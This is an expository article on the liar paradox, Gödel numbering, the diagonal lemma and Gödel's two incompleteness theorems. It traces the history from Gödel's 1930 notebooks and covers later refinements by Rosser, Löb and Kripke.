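# The liar paradox, the diagonal lemma and Gödel's incompleteness theorems

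## The liar paradox and Gödel's change from truth to provability

The liar paradox is the contradiction that follows from a sentence such as "This sentence is not true." The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel (1931) used a sentence built in nearly the same way in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* to reach the incompleteness theorems, two results about the limits of formal proof. The first states that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentence of its own language, and the second that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The diagonal lemma generalizes the construction of these self-referring sentences. For any property that arithmetic can express, it gives an arithmetical sentence that ascribes that property to itself. Gödel's sentence ascribes unprovability to itself instead of untruth,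 and so leads to the first theorem rather than to a contradiction.

### The contradiction

György Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, traces the clean form of the puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. A man says that he is lying, and the puzzle is whether what he says is true or false. The better-known version, in which Epimenides the Cretan says that Cretans always lie, is weaker because his remark can be false without contradiction. Logicians now work with a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true", which involves no speaker or lying.

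The other ingredient is a principle about truth. Write ⌜A⌝ for a name of the sentence A (in arithmetic it will be a numeral that codes A). The T-schema, which goes back to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, consists of all equivalences of the form

True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* has handy names for the two directions. *Capture* is the step from A to True(⌜A⌝), and *release* is the step back from True(⌜A⌝) to A. The liar needs both:

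1. L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), by the construction of L.
2. Suppose True(⌜L⌝).
3. Then L, by release.
4. Then ¬True(⌜L⌝), by line 1, which contradicts line 2.
5. Suppose instead ¬True(⌜L⌝).
6. Then L, by line 1.
7. Then True(⌜L⌝), by capture, which contradicts line 5.

By the law of excluded middle, one of the two suppositions must hold, so there is a contradiction either way. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the problem extends beyond the liar sentence.

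It matters that L says "not true" rather than "false", because a sentence with no truth value is still not true. The argument therefore resumes at line 5 even if one replies that L is neither true nor false. That reply could block the argument if L called itself false instead.

Self-reference alone does not produce a paradox. Serény's example is the sentence "'consists of four words' consists of four words", which applies a phrase to itself and is true. Self-reference can also be accidental. Someone may write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without noticing that he is in room 101.

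A truth-teller, a sentence that says of itself that it is true, poses the opposite problem to the liar. Unlike the liar, which can have neither truth value, it can be true or false without conflicting with the T-schema.

### Provable in a given system

Replacing "true" in the liar sentence with "provable" requires a definition of proof. A *formal system* F consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all specified precisely enough that a machine can check whether something is a proof. A *proof* in F is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The systems relevant here all contain basic arithmetic.

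F is *consistent* if it proves no sentence together with its negation. It is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves the sentence or proves its negation. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, since it proves everything. F is *sound* if every sentence of arithmetic that it proves is true of the natural numbers.

A sound system is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent system need not be sound. If a sound system F cannot prove some true sentence, adding the negation of that sentence to its axioms gives a system that is still consistent but proves a falsehood. In his influential programme for the foundations of mathematics, David Hilbert had replaced the requirement that no false proposition be provable with the requirement of consistency. Gödel dwelt on the difference between consistency and soundness in his notes of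 1930, and wrote that people had paid little attention to it.

"Provable" always means provable in some given system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths that nobody can prove at all. Any sentence A that a system F fails to prove has a one-line proof in the system formed by adding A to F as an axiom. But the theorem also applies to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. If ZFC can't prove an arithmetical truth, then that truth has no proof that mathematicians now accept without argument.

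### The work of 1930

Gödel did not set out to find an unprovable sentence. In 1928 Hilbert asked for a proof that number theory is complete. Gödel's 1929 dissertation answered a related question by showing that the rules of first-order logic suffice to derive every logically valid formula. A draft of its table of contents lists a chapter on the completeness of arithmetic. Two accounts of what came next differ slightly.

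The later account is Gödel's own, from conversations that the logician Hao Wang wrote down. Gödel was trying to reduce the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, to that of arithmetic. He represented real numbers by arithmetical predicates and found that he needed the concept of arithmetical truth to verify the axioms of analysis, but then discovered that arithmetic cannot define it. Richard Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’* that reasoning close to the liar paradox showed Gödel that truth is undefinable, whereas arithmetic can express provability from given axioms. Truth and provability therefore cannot coincide, so a system that proves only truths must leave some truth unproved. This argument shows that an undecidable sentence exists, one that the system neither proves nor refutes, but it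 does not produce an example.

The earlier account is in two shorthand notebooks, which Jan von Plato translated in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?* Gödel began the work around May 1930, using the system of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from a few axioms and rules. His drafts from that summer start by defining truth for the system's sentences, from the simplest upwards. A negation is true when the negated sentence is not, and a disjunction is true when at least one of its parts is. A generalization "For all x, F(x)" should be true when F(a) is true for every name a, but the system also has generalizations about classes of numbers. There are uncountably many classes and only countably many names, so some classes have no name. Gödel therefore treated formulas as abstract sequences and put the classes themselves where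 their names would have stood.

Using the definition, he argued by induction that "each provable proposition is true", because the axioms are true and the rules lead from truths to truths. He then constructed a sentence which states that it is itself unprovable in *Principia*. If *Principia* proved the sentence, the sentence would be true and therefore unprovable. If *Principia* proved its negation, the negation would be true, so the sentence would be provable and hence also true. Both cases are contradictory, so *Principia* proves neither the sentence nor its negation. The sentence is therefore true, since it states that it is unprovable.

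In Gödel's recollection, the undefinability of truth comes first and incompleteness follows from it, but in the notebooks the order is reversed. In a footnote a few pages before the draft of a talk for a conference in Königsberg, Gödel derives undefinability as a corollary. He had shown that *Principia* stays incomplete when true axioms are added, as long as the system can define the class of added axioms. If it could define the class of all its true sentences, adding them all as axioms would make it complete, contradicting the theorem. Both accounts can be right, since the recollection is about truth in arithmetic and the footnote is about truth in *Principia*, and the notebooks may begin after the first insight. Von Plato only remarks that Gödel's later words differ from those of 1930.

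The theorem that truth is undefinable carries Tarski's name, but Zach describes Gödel as having anticipated him. The footnote is better evidence than the recollection because it dates from the time, and it indicates that Gödel had the result by about the end of summer 1930, before Tarski's treatise on truth appeared. Gödel did not publish it, and the notebooks cannot show when Tarski first had the idea. Gödel credited Tarski, who had lectured in Vienna in February 1930 and talked with him there, with independently arriving at the related idea of *defining* truth for a formal language.

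### Why truth left the proof

That summer Gödel was willing to use all of set theory in his argument. He compared this to analytic number theory, where mathematicians prove facts about whole numbers with much more powerful methods. At the Königsberg conference, on 5–7 September 1930, he announced in a discussion that there are undecidable sentences. In the drafts he wrote afterwards, the proof no longer depends on the concept of truth.

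His reasons are in those drafts. He calls "contentful correctness", his phrase for truth under the intended interpretation, a suspicious notion, and adds "think just of the axiom of choice". This axiom allows one to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking, and many mathematicians of the time distrusted it. It was an axiom of Gödel's system, so to prove that every theorem is true he had to prove that the axiom of choice is true, and he had noted that this proof requires the axiom of choice. A sceptic about infinite sets could have rejected the whole result on that ground. The published proof therefore assumes only that the system satisfies a strengthened form of consistency, a condition that concerns which formulas are provable and does not mention truth.

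Gödel stopped relying on the notion of correctness in his rigorous proof, but he kept the word "correctness" in the informal outline of the drafts that von Plato places after the Königsberg conference, and in the introduction of the printed paper. Von Plato therefore overstates the change when he writes that even the word vanishes from the notes after Königsberg. R. B. Braithwaite, who introduced the English translation of Gödel's paper, observes that the introductory outline mixes considerations of truth and provability, and that nobody explicitly distinguished the two until Tarski did a year or two later.

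### The sketch in the 1931 paper

The outline starts with a list R₁, R₂, R₃, and so on, of all formulas of *Principia* with one free variable for a natural number, such as "x is even". Let Rₙ(k) be the sentence formed by replacing the variable in the n-th formula with the numeral for k. The sentences R₁(1), R₂(2), R₃(3), and so on each apply a formula to its own place in the list. Let K be the set of numbers n for which *Principia* does not prove Rₙ(n).

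Once numbers code the formulas of *Principia*, its language can express the list, the substitution of numerals and provability in *Principia*. It can therefore also express membership in K, so some formula with one free variable expresses "x belongs to K". That formula is in the list, at some position q.

R_q(q) means that q belongs to K, and by the definition of K this means that *Principia* does not prove R_q(q). If *Principia* proved R_q(q), then R_q(q) would be correct, so q would belong to K and *Principia* would not prove R_q(q). If *Principia* proved the negation of R_q(q), then q would not belong to K, so *Principia* would also prove R_q(q), and the system would contain a contradiction.

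Gödel replied in a footnote to the charge that such a sentence is circular. The sentence refers to a definite formula, the one obtained by substituting a definite numeral into the q-th formula in the list. It turns out only afterwards, "by accident" as he says, that this formula is the sentence itself.

Gödel also wrote that "the analogy between this result and Richard's antinomy leaps to the eye", and he saw "a close relationship with the 'liar' antinomy" too. Richard's antinomy, which the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905, starts with a list of all the real numbers that a finite string of words can define. We can then define a new number that differs from the n-th number on the list in its n-th decimal place. This definition is itself a finite string of words, so the new number should be on the list, but it differs from every number there.

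In later life Gödel often said that he had found his theorem by thinking about the liar paradox and replacing "false" with "unprovable". Von Plato accepts this as an explanation of the idea, but objects that it gives little clue to how anyone would start thinking that way. He looks instead to what Gödel was reading. Library slips show that on 13 May 1930 Gödel borrowed a long paper by the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, which points out that the propositions about numbers which a formal language can express fit into a single alphabetical list. Each formula on such a list picks out a set of numbers. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument then yields a set D that none of them picks out, where n belongs to D exactly when the n-th formula is not true of n. It would be natural to ask whether arithmetic can describe D. It cannot, because a formula on the list would then pick out D. Replacing "not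 true" with "not provable" in the definition of D gives K, which the system can describe.

This is a reconstruction, and a library slip proves only that Gödel borrowed the paper. The notebooks give it some support. In the early drafts Gödel compares the proof with Richard's antinomy, a diagonal argument over a list, and he mentions the liar by name only after Königsberg, at first as "the Cretan inference". In a lecture of September 1931 he again presented the proof as a diagonal argument over a list of predicates. Von Plato himself thinks the real discovery was how to express provability in a system inside that same system, and how to construct there a sentence that states its own unprovability. He does not think the idea of a diagonal set was the hard part.

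## Gödel numbering and the diagonal lemma

In his sketch, Gödel assumes that a language about numbers can express facts about its own formulas. But a formula is a string of signs, and the variables of arithmetic range only over numbers. Gödel therefore assigned every string a number, so that a statement about a string can be expressed as a statement about its number.

### Coding strings as numbers

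Gödel first gave each sign a number. Zach lists them: 1 for "0", 3 for the successor sign (here "succ", so that "succ 0" is a name for 1), 5 for "¬", 7 for "or", 9 for "for all", 11 and 13 for the two brackets, and the primes from 17 upwards for variables that range over numbers. If the signs of a string have the numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, and so on, the *Gödel number* of the string is

2^n₁ · 3^n₂ · 5^n₃ · …

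with one prime for each sign.

| String | Numbers of its signs | Gödel number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2¹ = 2 |
| succ 0 | 3, 1 | 2³ · 3¹ = 24 |
| succ succ 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 2³ · 3³ · 5¹ = 1080 |

These three strings are *numerals*, the standard names of 0, 1 and 2. A number is easy to confuse with the Gödel number of its numeral, but the two are different. For example, the numeral for 2 has the Gödel number 1080.

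Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, so factorizing a string's Gödel number recovers the string. Some numbers code nothing, such as 10, which is 2 · 5 and skips the prime 3. Gödel coded a proof by the same method, with the Gödel numbers of its formulas as exponents. A proof cannot be mistaken for a formula, because the numbers of signs are all odd and the Gödel numbers of strings are all even.

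Facts about strings now correspond to facts about numbers. A string begins with "¬" exactly when its Gödel number is divisible by 32 but not by 64. Negating a formula with Gödel number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c moves each exponent to the next prime and puts 2⁵ in front, giving 2⁵ · 3^a · 5^b · 7^c. Gödel built up 45 such functions and relations, ending with "x codes a proof of y". All 45 are *primitive recursive*, which means roughly that one can calculate them step by step, with the maximum number of steps known in advance. But the 46th, "y is provable", means that some x codes a proof of y, and a search for such an x has no limit.

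The coding uses powers, but the usual language of arithmetic has signs only for addition and multiplication. Gödel had at first represented formulas as sequences of numbers, which a system like *Principia* can handle directly. According to Zach, the mathematician John von Neumann asked at Königsberg whether number theory itself has undecidable sentences, and this question suggested a simplification. Gödel then used the Chinese remainder theorem to code any finite sequence by two numbers, b and c. The terms of the sequence are the remainders when b is divided by 1 + c, 1 + 2c, 1 + 3c, and so on. For instance, 67 and 2 code the sequence 1, 2, 4, since 67 leaves those remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. Remainders can be defined with only addition and multiplication, so the language can express "2² = 4" by stating that some b and c code a sequence that starts with 1, doubles at each step and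 has 4 in third place.

### What the system can check

It is one thing for the language to express a relation, and another for the system F to prove the right sentences about it. A formula R(x, y) *represents* a relation in F if, for all numbers m and n,

- F proves R(m, n) whenever the relation holds between m and n, and
- F proves ¬R(m, n) whenever it does not.

Inside a formula, a letter for a particular number stands for its numeral, and ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of A's Gödel number. The formula x = y + y represents "x is twice y", because F proves 6 = 3 + 3 and ¬(7 = 3 + 3), and likewise for every other pair. Peter Smith, in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, prefers "capture" to "represent", as a reminder of "case-by-case prove".

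This requires very little arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Robinson arithmetic, a system with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication and no principle of induction. It represents every relation that a machine can decide, and no consistent formal system represents more. It can represent these relations because a machine's calculation is a finite record, which F can verify by working out particular sums and products. Gödel asserted the corresponding theorem for his own system in 1931 but only sketched its proof.

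A machine can decide whether x codes a proof of y, so some formula Prf(x, y) represents this relation in F. Let Prov(y) be the formula ∃x Prf(x, y), which states that y has a proof in F. If F proves A, then some number m codes the proof, so F proves Prf(m, ⌜A⌝) and therefore Prov(⌜A⌝).

Unprovability is harder to establish within F than provability. If F does not prove A, then F proves ¬Prf(0, ⌜A⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜A⌝), ¬Prf(2, ⌜A⌝) and so on for every number. But a finite proof cannot use all of these infinitely many theorems, so F may be unable to prove the single generalization that no number codes a proof of A.

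### Self-reference without "this"

Under Gödel's coding, no formula can contain the numeral of its own Gödel number, so a formula cannot ascribe a property to itself by having the form A(n), where n is its own Gödel number. The numeral for n consists of n copies of "succ" followed by "0", so it has n + 1 signs. Its Gödel number is therefore a product of powers of n + 1 different primes, which is at least 2^(n+1) and so larger than n. A formula that contains the numeral is longer and has an even larger Gödel number.

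A formula can instead *describe* its own Gödel number. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Self-reference* introduce the diagonal lemma with an English sentence that works this way, found by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. The sentence consists of the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation", preceded by the same phrase in quotation marks. Appending the phrase to its quotation produces this same sentence, so it is a liar sentence that ascribes falsehood to itself without using the word "this".

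The method works for any property. Here is a harmless case:

"Yields a sentence of twenty-four words when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence of twenty-four words when appended to its own quotation.

This sentence is true if "twenty-four" counts as one word. It quotes only half of itself and gives instructions for building the whole from that half, so it doesn't need to quote itself in full.

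In arithmetic, a formula with a free variable takes the place of the verb phrase, and the numeral for the formula's Gödel number takes the place of the quotation. Substituting that numeral for the variable corresponds to appending the phrase to its own quotation.

### The diagonal lemma

The lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

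Any sentence D with this property is a *fixed point* of A(x). The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

Let S(x, y, z) represent the relation "z is the Gödel number of the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for y in place of the variable in the formula with Gödel number x". This substitution is a mechanical operation on strings, so F can represent it. Setting y equal to x puts the numeral for a formula's own Gödel number into that formula.

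1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. It states that the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into formula number x has the property A.
2. B(x) is itself a formula with one free variable. Let k be its Gödel number.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(k, k, y)].
4. Let m be the Gödel number of D. Formula number k is B(x), and putting the numeral for k into B(x) gives B(k), which is D. The result of the substitution that D describes is therefore D itself, with Gödel number m.
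5. F can verify this substitution, and so proves ∀y[S(k, k, y) ↔ y = m].
6. By steps 3 and 5, F proves D ↔ ∃y[A(y) ∧ y = m].
7. The right-hand side is equivalent to A(m), and m is the Gödel number of D. So F proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Step 5 needs slightly more than representability, because F must prove the general statement that no y other than m satisfies S(k, k, y). Representability gives only S(k, k, m) and, separately for each other number j, ¬S(k, k, j). If the chosen formula S does not provide the general statement, one can replace S(x, y, z) with "z is the least number for which S(x, y, z) holds". F can then rule out the finitely many numbers below m one at a time, and it can rule out every number above m because S(k, k, m) holds.

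The sentence D contains the numeral for k, and D's Gödel number m is larger than k, as the argument about lengths requires. D refers to m only as the result of a substitution.

Each step of the proof is easy to check, yet many logicians find it unsatisfying. Salehi (2020), in *On the Diagonal Lemma of Gödel and Carnap*, counts essentially one proof in the literature since 1934, which is tricky enough that many authors have tried to avoid the lemma. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes Vann McGee's remark that the lemma "has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone", and explains the proof through a paradox that Kurt Grelling and Leonard Nelson published in 1908. In this paradox, an adjective is *heterological* if it does not apply to itself. "Long" is heterological because it isn't a long word, while "short" is not heterological. So "heterological"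 is heterological if and only if it is not. B(x) has the same form, with A in place of falsehood. It means that applying x to itself yields something with the property A. If A meant "is false", B would mean "is heterological", and D would be the sentence "'Heterological' is heterological".

The lemma is named for its likeness to Cantor's diagonal argument. The formulas can be arranged in a table with a row for each formula and a column for each number, where each entry is the sentence formed by putting the column's number into the row's formula. The diagonal entries are the formulas applied to their own Gödel numbers, and B(x) ascribes A to each of these sentences. Cantor's argument changes every entry on a table's diagonal to produce a row that is not in the table. But B is one of the formulas in this table, in row k. D is the entry where row k crosses the diagonal, so it must agree with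 the result of ascribing A to D. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives both Cantor's result and the lemma from one scheme, in which the altered diagonal can be a row of the table only if the alteration leaves some entry unchanged.

Gödel carried out the construction in 1931 for a single property, unprovability. The general lemma is usually credited to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in a book of 1934, and Gaifman (2004) gave him this credit in a seminar talk. Smith disagrees in a message to a logicians' mailing list, quoted and answered by Harry (2012) in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*. Smith argues that Carnap showed only that D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is *true* for a suitable D, not that F *proves* it.

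Harry asks whether the provable version simply follows from the completeness theorem for first-order logic. It does not follow directly, because that theorem guarantees a proof in F only for sentences that are true under every interpretation satisfying F's axioms, and Carnap's result concerned the intended interpretation. Step 5 fills this gap. Carnap deserves credit for seeing that the construction works for any property, but the modern lemma is a little stronger than what he proved. The difference matters because Gödel wanted a proof that does not rely on truth.

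### Equivalence and self-reference

Logicians often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this description suggests too much. D and A(⌜D⌝) are different strings with different Gödel numbers. The lemma guarantees only that F proves them equivalent, so they have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning.

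For example, let A(x) be "x is even". In Gödel's coding, every string has an even Gödel number, because the product starts with a power of 2. F proves both 0 = 0 and that the Gödel number of "0 = 0" is even, so it proves that the two statements are equivalent. This makes "0 = 0" a fixed point of A(x), although "0 = 0" is not about its own Gödel number. By the same reasoning, every theorem of F is a fixed point of A(x). Some other formulas have one fixed point that F proves and another that F refutes.

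The sentence D in the proof has a better claim to be about itself than "0 = 0", because it contains a description that only its own Gödel number fits. Grabmayr and Visser (2020), in *Self-Reference Upfront*, distinguish this kind of self-reference, which uses the quantifier "there is a y", from self-reference by a term that denotes the sentence's own Gödel number. Adding a function sign to the language makes the second kind possible. Let diag(x) denote the Gödel number of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into the formula with Gödel number x, and let k now be the Gödel number of A(diag(x)). The term diag(k) then denotes the Gödel number of A(diag(k)), the sentence in which it occurs. With suitable axioms for the new sign, F proves this as an equation between numbers, which is stronger than an equivalence between sentences.

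The term diag(k) is a description, but the American philosopher Saul Kripke thought that a plain name would do. Suppose somebody gives the name "Jack" to the string of marks "Jack is short". The string exists before anyone interprets it, so naming it is not circular, and once named it becomes a meaningful sentence about itself. In a footnote, Gödel defends his sentence by saying that it turns out only afterwards to refer to itself, which might suggest that a more direct construction would be circular. To remove that impression, Kripke (2020) proves the incompleteness theorem by direct self-reference in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*.

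One of his methods changes the Gödel numbering. He starts the prime powers at 3 instead of 2, so that all the original Gödel numbers are odd and the even numbers are free. He then lists the formulas with at most one free variable as A₁(x), A₂(x), and so on. For each n, let kₙ be the original Gödel number of

∃x(x = n ∧ Aₙ(x)).

This number depends only on n and Aₙ, so it is fixed before the next step. Now replace the numeral for n by the numeral for 2kₙ, which gives

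∃x(x = 2kₙ ∧ Aₙ(x)),

and assign this new formula the Gödel number 2kₙ in place of its original one. It now contains the numeral of its own Gödel number and ascribes Aₙ to that number. All other formulas keep their original numbers. No two formulas share a number, and a machine can still translate in both directions. If Aₙ is "not provable in F", the result is a sentence that ascribes unprovability to itself by its own numeral.

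Kripke concedes that this numbering is somewhat artificial. It violates *monotonicity*, the requirement that an expression have a larger Gödel number than each of its parts, and some logicians reject any numbering that does so. Grabmayr and Visser prove that if the numerals are strings of "succ", no monotonic numbering allows a formula of this kind for every property. But with shorter numerals, built by repeated doubling, they construct a monotonic numbering in which, for every A(x), some formula A(n) contains the numeral of its own Gödel number. The usual numeral for 1023 has 1024 signs, and the shorter one has 71. The indirectness of the usual proof therefore comes from a choice of numerals and codes, and arithmetic does not require it.

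Kripke prefers to keep a conventional numbering and add names. For each formula Aᵢ(x) he introduces a new constant aᵢ, with an axiom stating that aᵢ equals the Gödel number of Aᵢ(aᵢ). A constant is a single sign however large the number it names, so the argument about lengths does not apply. The axioms add no new arithmetical theorems, because replacing each constant in a proof with the corresponding numeral gives a proof in the original system. This is the arithmetical counterpart of "Jack is short", and it answers the charge that Gödel's theorem depends on a roundabout form of self-reference. Kripke makes the claim only for sentences. He does not find it obvious that a *proposition*, the thing a sentence expresses, can refer to itself so directly, and he allows that Gödel may have had this in mind.

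## Why "this sentence is unprovable" gives incompleteness and not a contradiction

For the formula ¬Prov(x), which expresses "x has no proof in F", the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G such that

F proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Any such fixed point G is a *Gödel sentence* of F. The liar sentence L is a fixed point of ¬True(x) in the same way, but G leads to two facts about what F cannot prove.

### The two halves of the first theorem

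Suppose F proves G. Then F also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) whenever it proves A. But F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), which follows from G and the equivalence G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). F is then inconsistent, so if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Consistency is not enough to show that F does not prove ¬G. Suppose F is consistent and proves ¬G. Then F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), which states that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, so F proves a falsehood. This does not make F inconsistent, because F can prove of each number that it does not code a proof of G without proving that no number does.

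Gödel excluded this case by assuming *ω-consistency*. A system is ω-consistent if there is no formula A(x) for which it proves "some x has the property A" and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2), .... The argument needs this only for properties that a machine can check, so *1-consistency* is enough. F is 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "some number has the property A", where A is machine-checkable. A 1-consistent system is also consistent, since an inconsistent one proves everything, so if F is 1-consistent, it proves neither G nor ¬G.

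In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for both halves if the provability formula is changed. His formula Prov\*(x) states that some number y codes a proof of x and no smaller number codes a proof of the negation of x. If F is consistent, the same sentences satisfy Prov\* and Prov. Let R be a fixed point of ¬Prov\*(x).

- Suppose F proves R, and m codes the proof. If F is consistent, no number below m codes a proof of ¬R, and F can check these numbers one at a time. So F proves Prov\*(⌜R⌝), and hence ¬R, which makes it inconsistent.
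- Suppose F proves ¬R, and n codes the proof. If F is consistent, no number up to n codes a proof of R, and F can check this too. Any number above n fails the condition in Prov\*, because the smaller number n codes a proof of ¬R. So F proves ¬Prov\*(⌜R⌝), and hence R, which again makes it inconsistent.

F has only finitely many numbers to check in each case, so the argument does not need 1-consistency.

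### The step that F cannot take

The liar derivation uses both directions of the T-schema, release and capture. For provability, the counterpart of release is *reflection*, Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. The counterpart of capture is only the rule that if F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝). This rule applies only to sentences that F has already proved, so it cannot replace capture in the liar derivation, which applies capture to L under a supposition.

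That restriction does not block the contradiction by itself. If F also proved reflection for G, it could reason as follows:

1. Prov(⌜G⌝) → G, by reflection.
2. ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), because Prov(⌜G⌝) would give G by line 1 and ¬G by the construction of G.
3. G, by line 2 and the construction of G.
4. Prov(⌜G⌝), by the rule, because F has now proved G. This contradicts line 2.

If F proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Given this rule, a consistent F cannot prove reflection for G, which says that if G is provable, then G. The liar argument needs this step, so it fails for provability. It succeeds for truth because the T-schema includes the corresponding principle, release, for every sentence: if "A" is true, then A.

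If F is sound, every instance of reflection, Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, is true, but F does not prove some of them. F proves the instance for A whenever it proves A, since a conditional follows from its second part. Martin Löb showed that F proves no other instances.

### The second theorem

Let Con(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which states that F is consistent. Since F refutes 0 = 1, it proves that Con(F) is equivalent to Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1, which is reflection for 0 = 1. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F does not prove Con(F), so it does not prove reflection even for this simple equation, which does not refer to itself.

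The proof carries out the first half of the first theorem inside F. This takes more arithmetic than Robinson's seven axioms. Peano arithmetic, or PA, which adds the principle of induction, is sufficient. The proof uses three *derivability conditions*, in a form that Löb gave in 1955:

- If F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
- F proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.
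- F proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.

F can prove that if G is provable, then F is inconsistent. The argument inside F starts by assuming that G is provable. By the second condition, it is then provable that G is provable. F proves G → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so by the first and third conditions it is also provable that G is *not* provable. Hence 0 = 1 is provable. F therefore proves Con(F) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and so Con(F) → G. If F proved Con(F), it would also prove G, which a consistent F does not do.

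F also proves the converse, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G. So F proves G ↔ Con(F), and it refutes G exactly when it proves its own inconsistency. The exact condition for G to be undecidable is therefore weaker than 1-consistency. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) gives it as the consistency of F + Con(F).

Adding Con(F) to F gives reflection for 0 = 1, but not for all sentences of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) cites the more general result that if F is 1-consistent, no consistent formal system obtained by adding axioms to F of the form "every number has such-and-such a checkable property" proves reflection for all the "there is a number" sentences.

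Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem in 1931. Cheng (2020) notes in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that Gödel promised the details in a later publication but never supplied them. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

The second theorem depends on how a formula expresses provability. With Rosser's formula Prov\*, F can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. Some number n codes a proof of ¬(0 = 1). F can prove that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1, and any larger number fails Rosser's condition. Prov\* therefore cannot satisfy all three derivability conditions, even though it is true of the same sentences as Prov when F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using a distinction that goes back to the logician Solomon Feferman, calls the first theorem *extensional* and the second *intensional*, since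 the second requires a formula that in some sense means that F is consistent.

### When G is true

*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2023) shows that we need a further premise to infer that G is true from the premises that G states its own unprovability and that G is unprovable. Gödel wrote in his introduction that this conclusion follows "at once". But G "states its own unprovability" in the sense that F proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and if F is unsound, this equivalence may be false.

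For an example, let F be PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and assume that PA is in fact consistent. PA does not prove Con(PA), by the second theorem, so one can add the negation of Con(PA) without contradiction. F is therefore consistent, although its new axiom is false. Every proof in PA is also a proof in F, and F can prove this, so F proves its own inconsistency, Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝). It also proves ¬(0 = 1). Since F refutes both sides of

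0 = 1 ↔ ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝),

it proves the equivalence, which makes 0 = 1 a Gödel sentence of F. F is consistent and so does not prove 0 = 1. Here is a sentence that is unprovable in F, and that F proves equivalent to its own unprovability, but that is plainly false.

A consistent system can prove its own inconsistency because its axioms may describe something other than the natural numbers. Such a system F has only *non-standard models*, structures that satisfy its axioms but contain extra elements beyond all the natural numbers. In such a model, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", though no natural number does. More generally, as Luo and Xu explain in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026), a consistent theory leaves a sentence undecided exactly when some of its models satisfy the sentence and others satisfy its negation.

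This F also refutes the Gödel sentence that the diagonal lemma constructs, and so proves it equivalent to 0 = 1. Consistency alone therefore cannot give the second half of the first theorem. The Gödel sentence is still true. Robinson arithmetic proves that it is equivalent to its own unprovability in F, and the axioms of Robinson arithmetic are true of the natural numbers, so the equivalence is true. Since F is consistent, the sentence is unprovable in F, and hence true.

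So if G comes from the lemma, it is true as long as F is consistent. For *all* Gödel sentences of F to be true, F must be sound, as Lajevardi and Salehi prove. If F is sound, the equivalence for each Gödel sentence is true, and the argument above applies. If F is unsound, it proves some false sentence B. For any Gödel sentence G, F then proves that B ∧ G is equivalent to G, and by the derivability conditions it proves that one is provable exactly when the other is. So B ∧ G is also a Gödel sentence of F, and it is false because B is false.

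Lajevardi and Salehi stress that the fallacy does not affect Gödel's theorems, and they allow that he may have had sound systems in mind. This is the natural reading, since his sketch assumes soundness. They also find the argument in early editions of two well-known textbooks, whose later editions removed or repaired it.

Whether we can know that G is true is a separate question. *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (Gheorghiu, 2026) reviews a dispute that began with Michael Dummett, who assumed in 1963 that we can always recognise G as true from outside the system. Crispin Wright objected that Gödel's construction shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and that we need a separate proof of consistency to conclude that G is true. The objection is strong because F itself proves this conditional, Con(F) → G, so a person who knows only the conditional knows nothing that F cannot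 prove.

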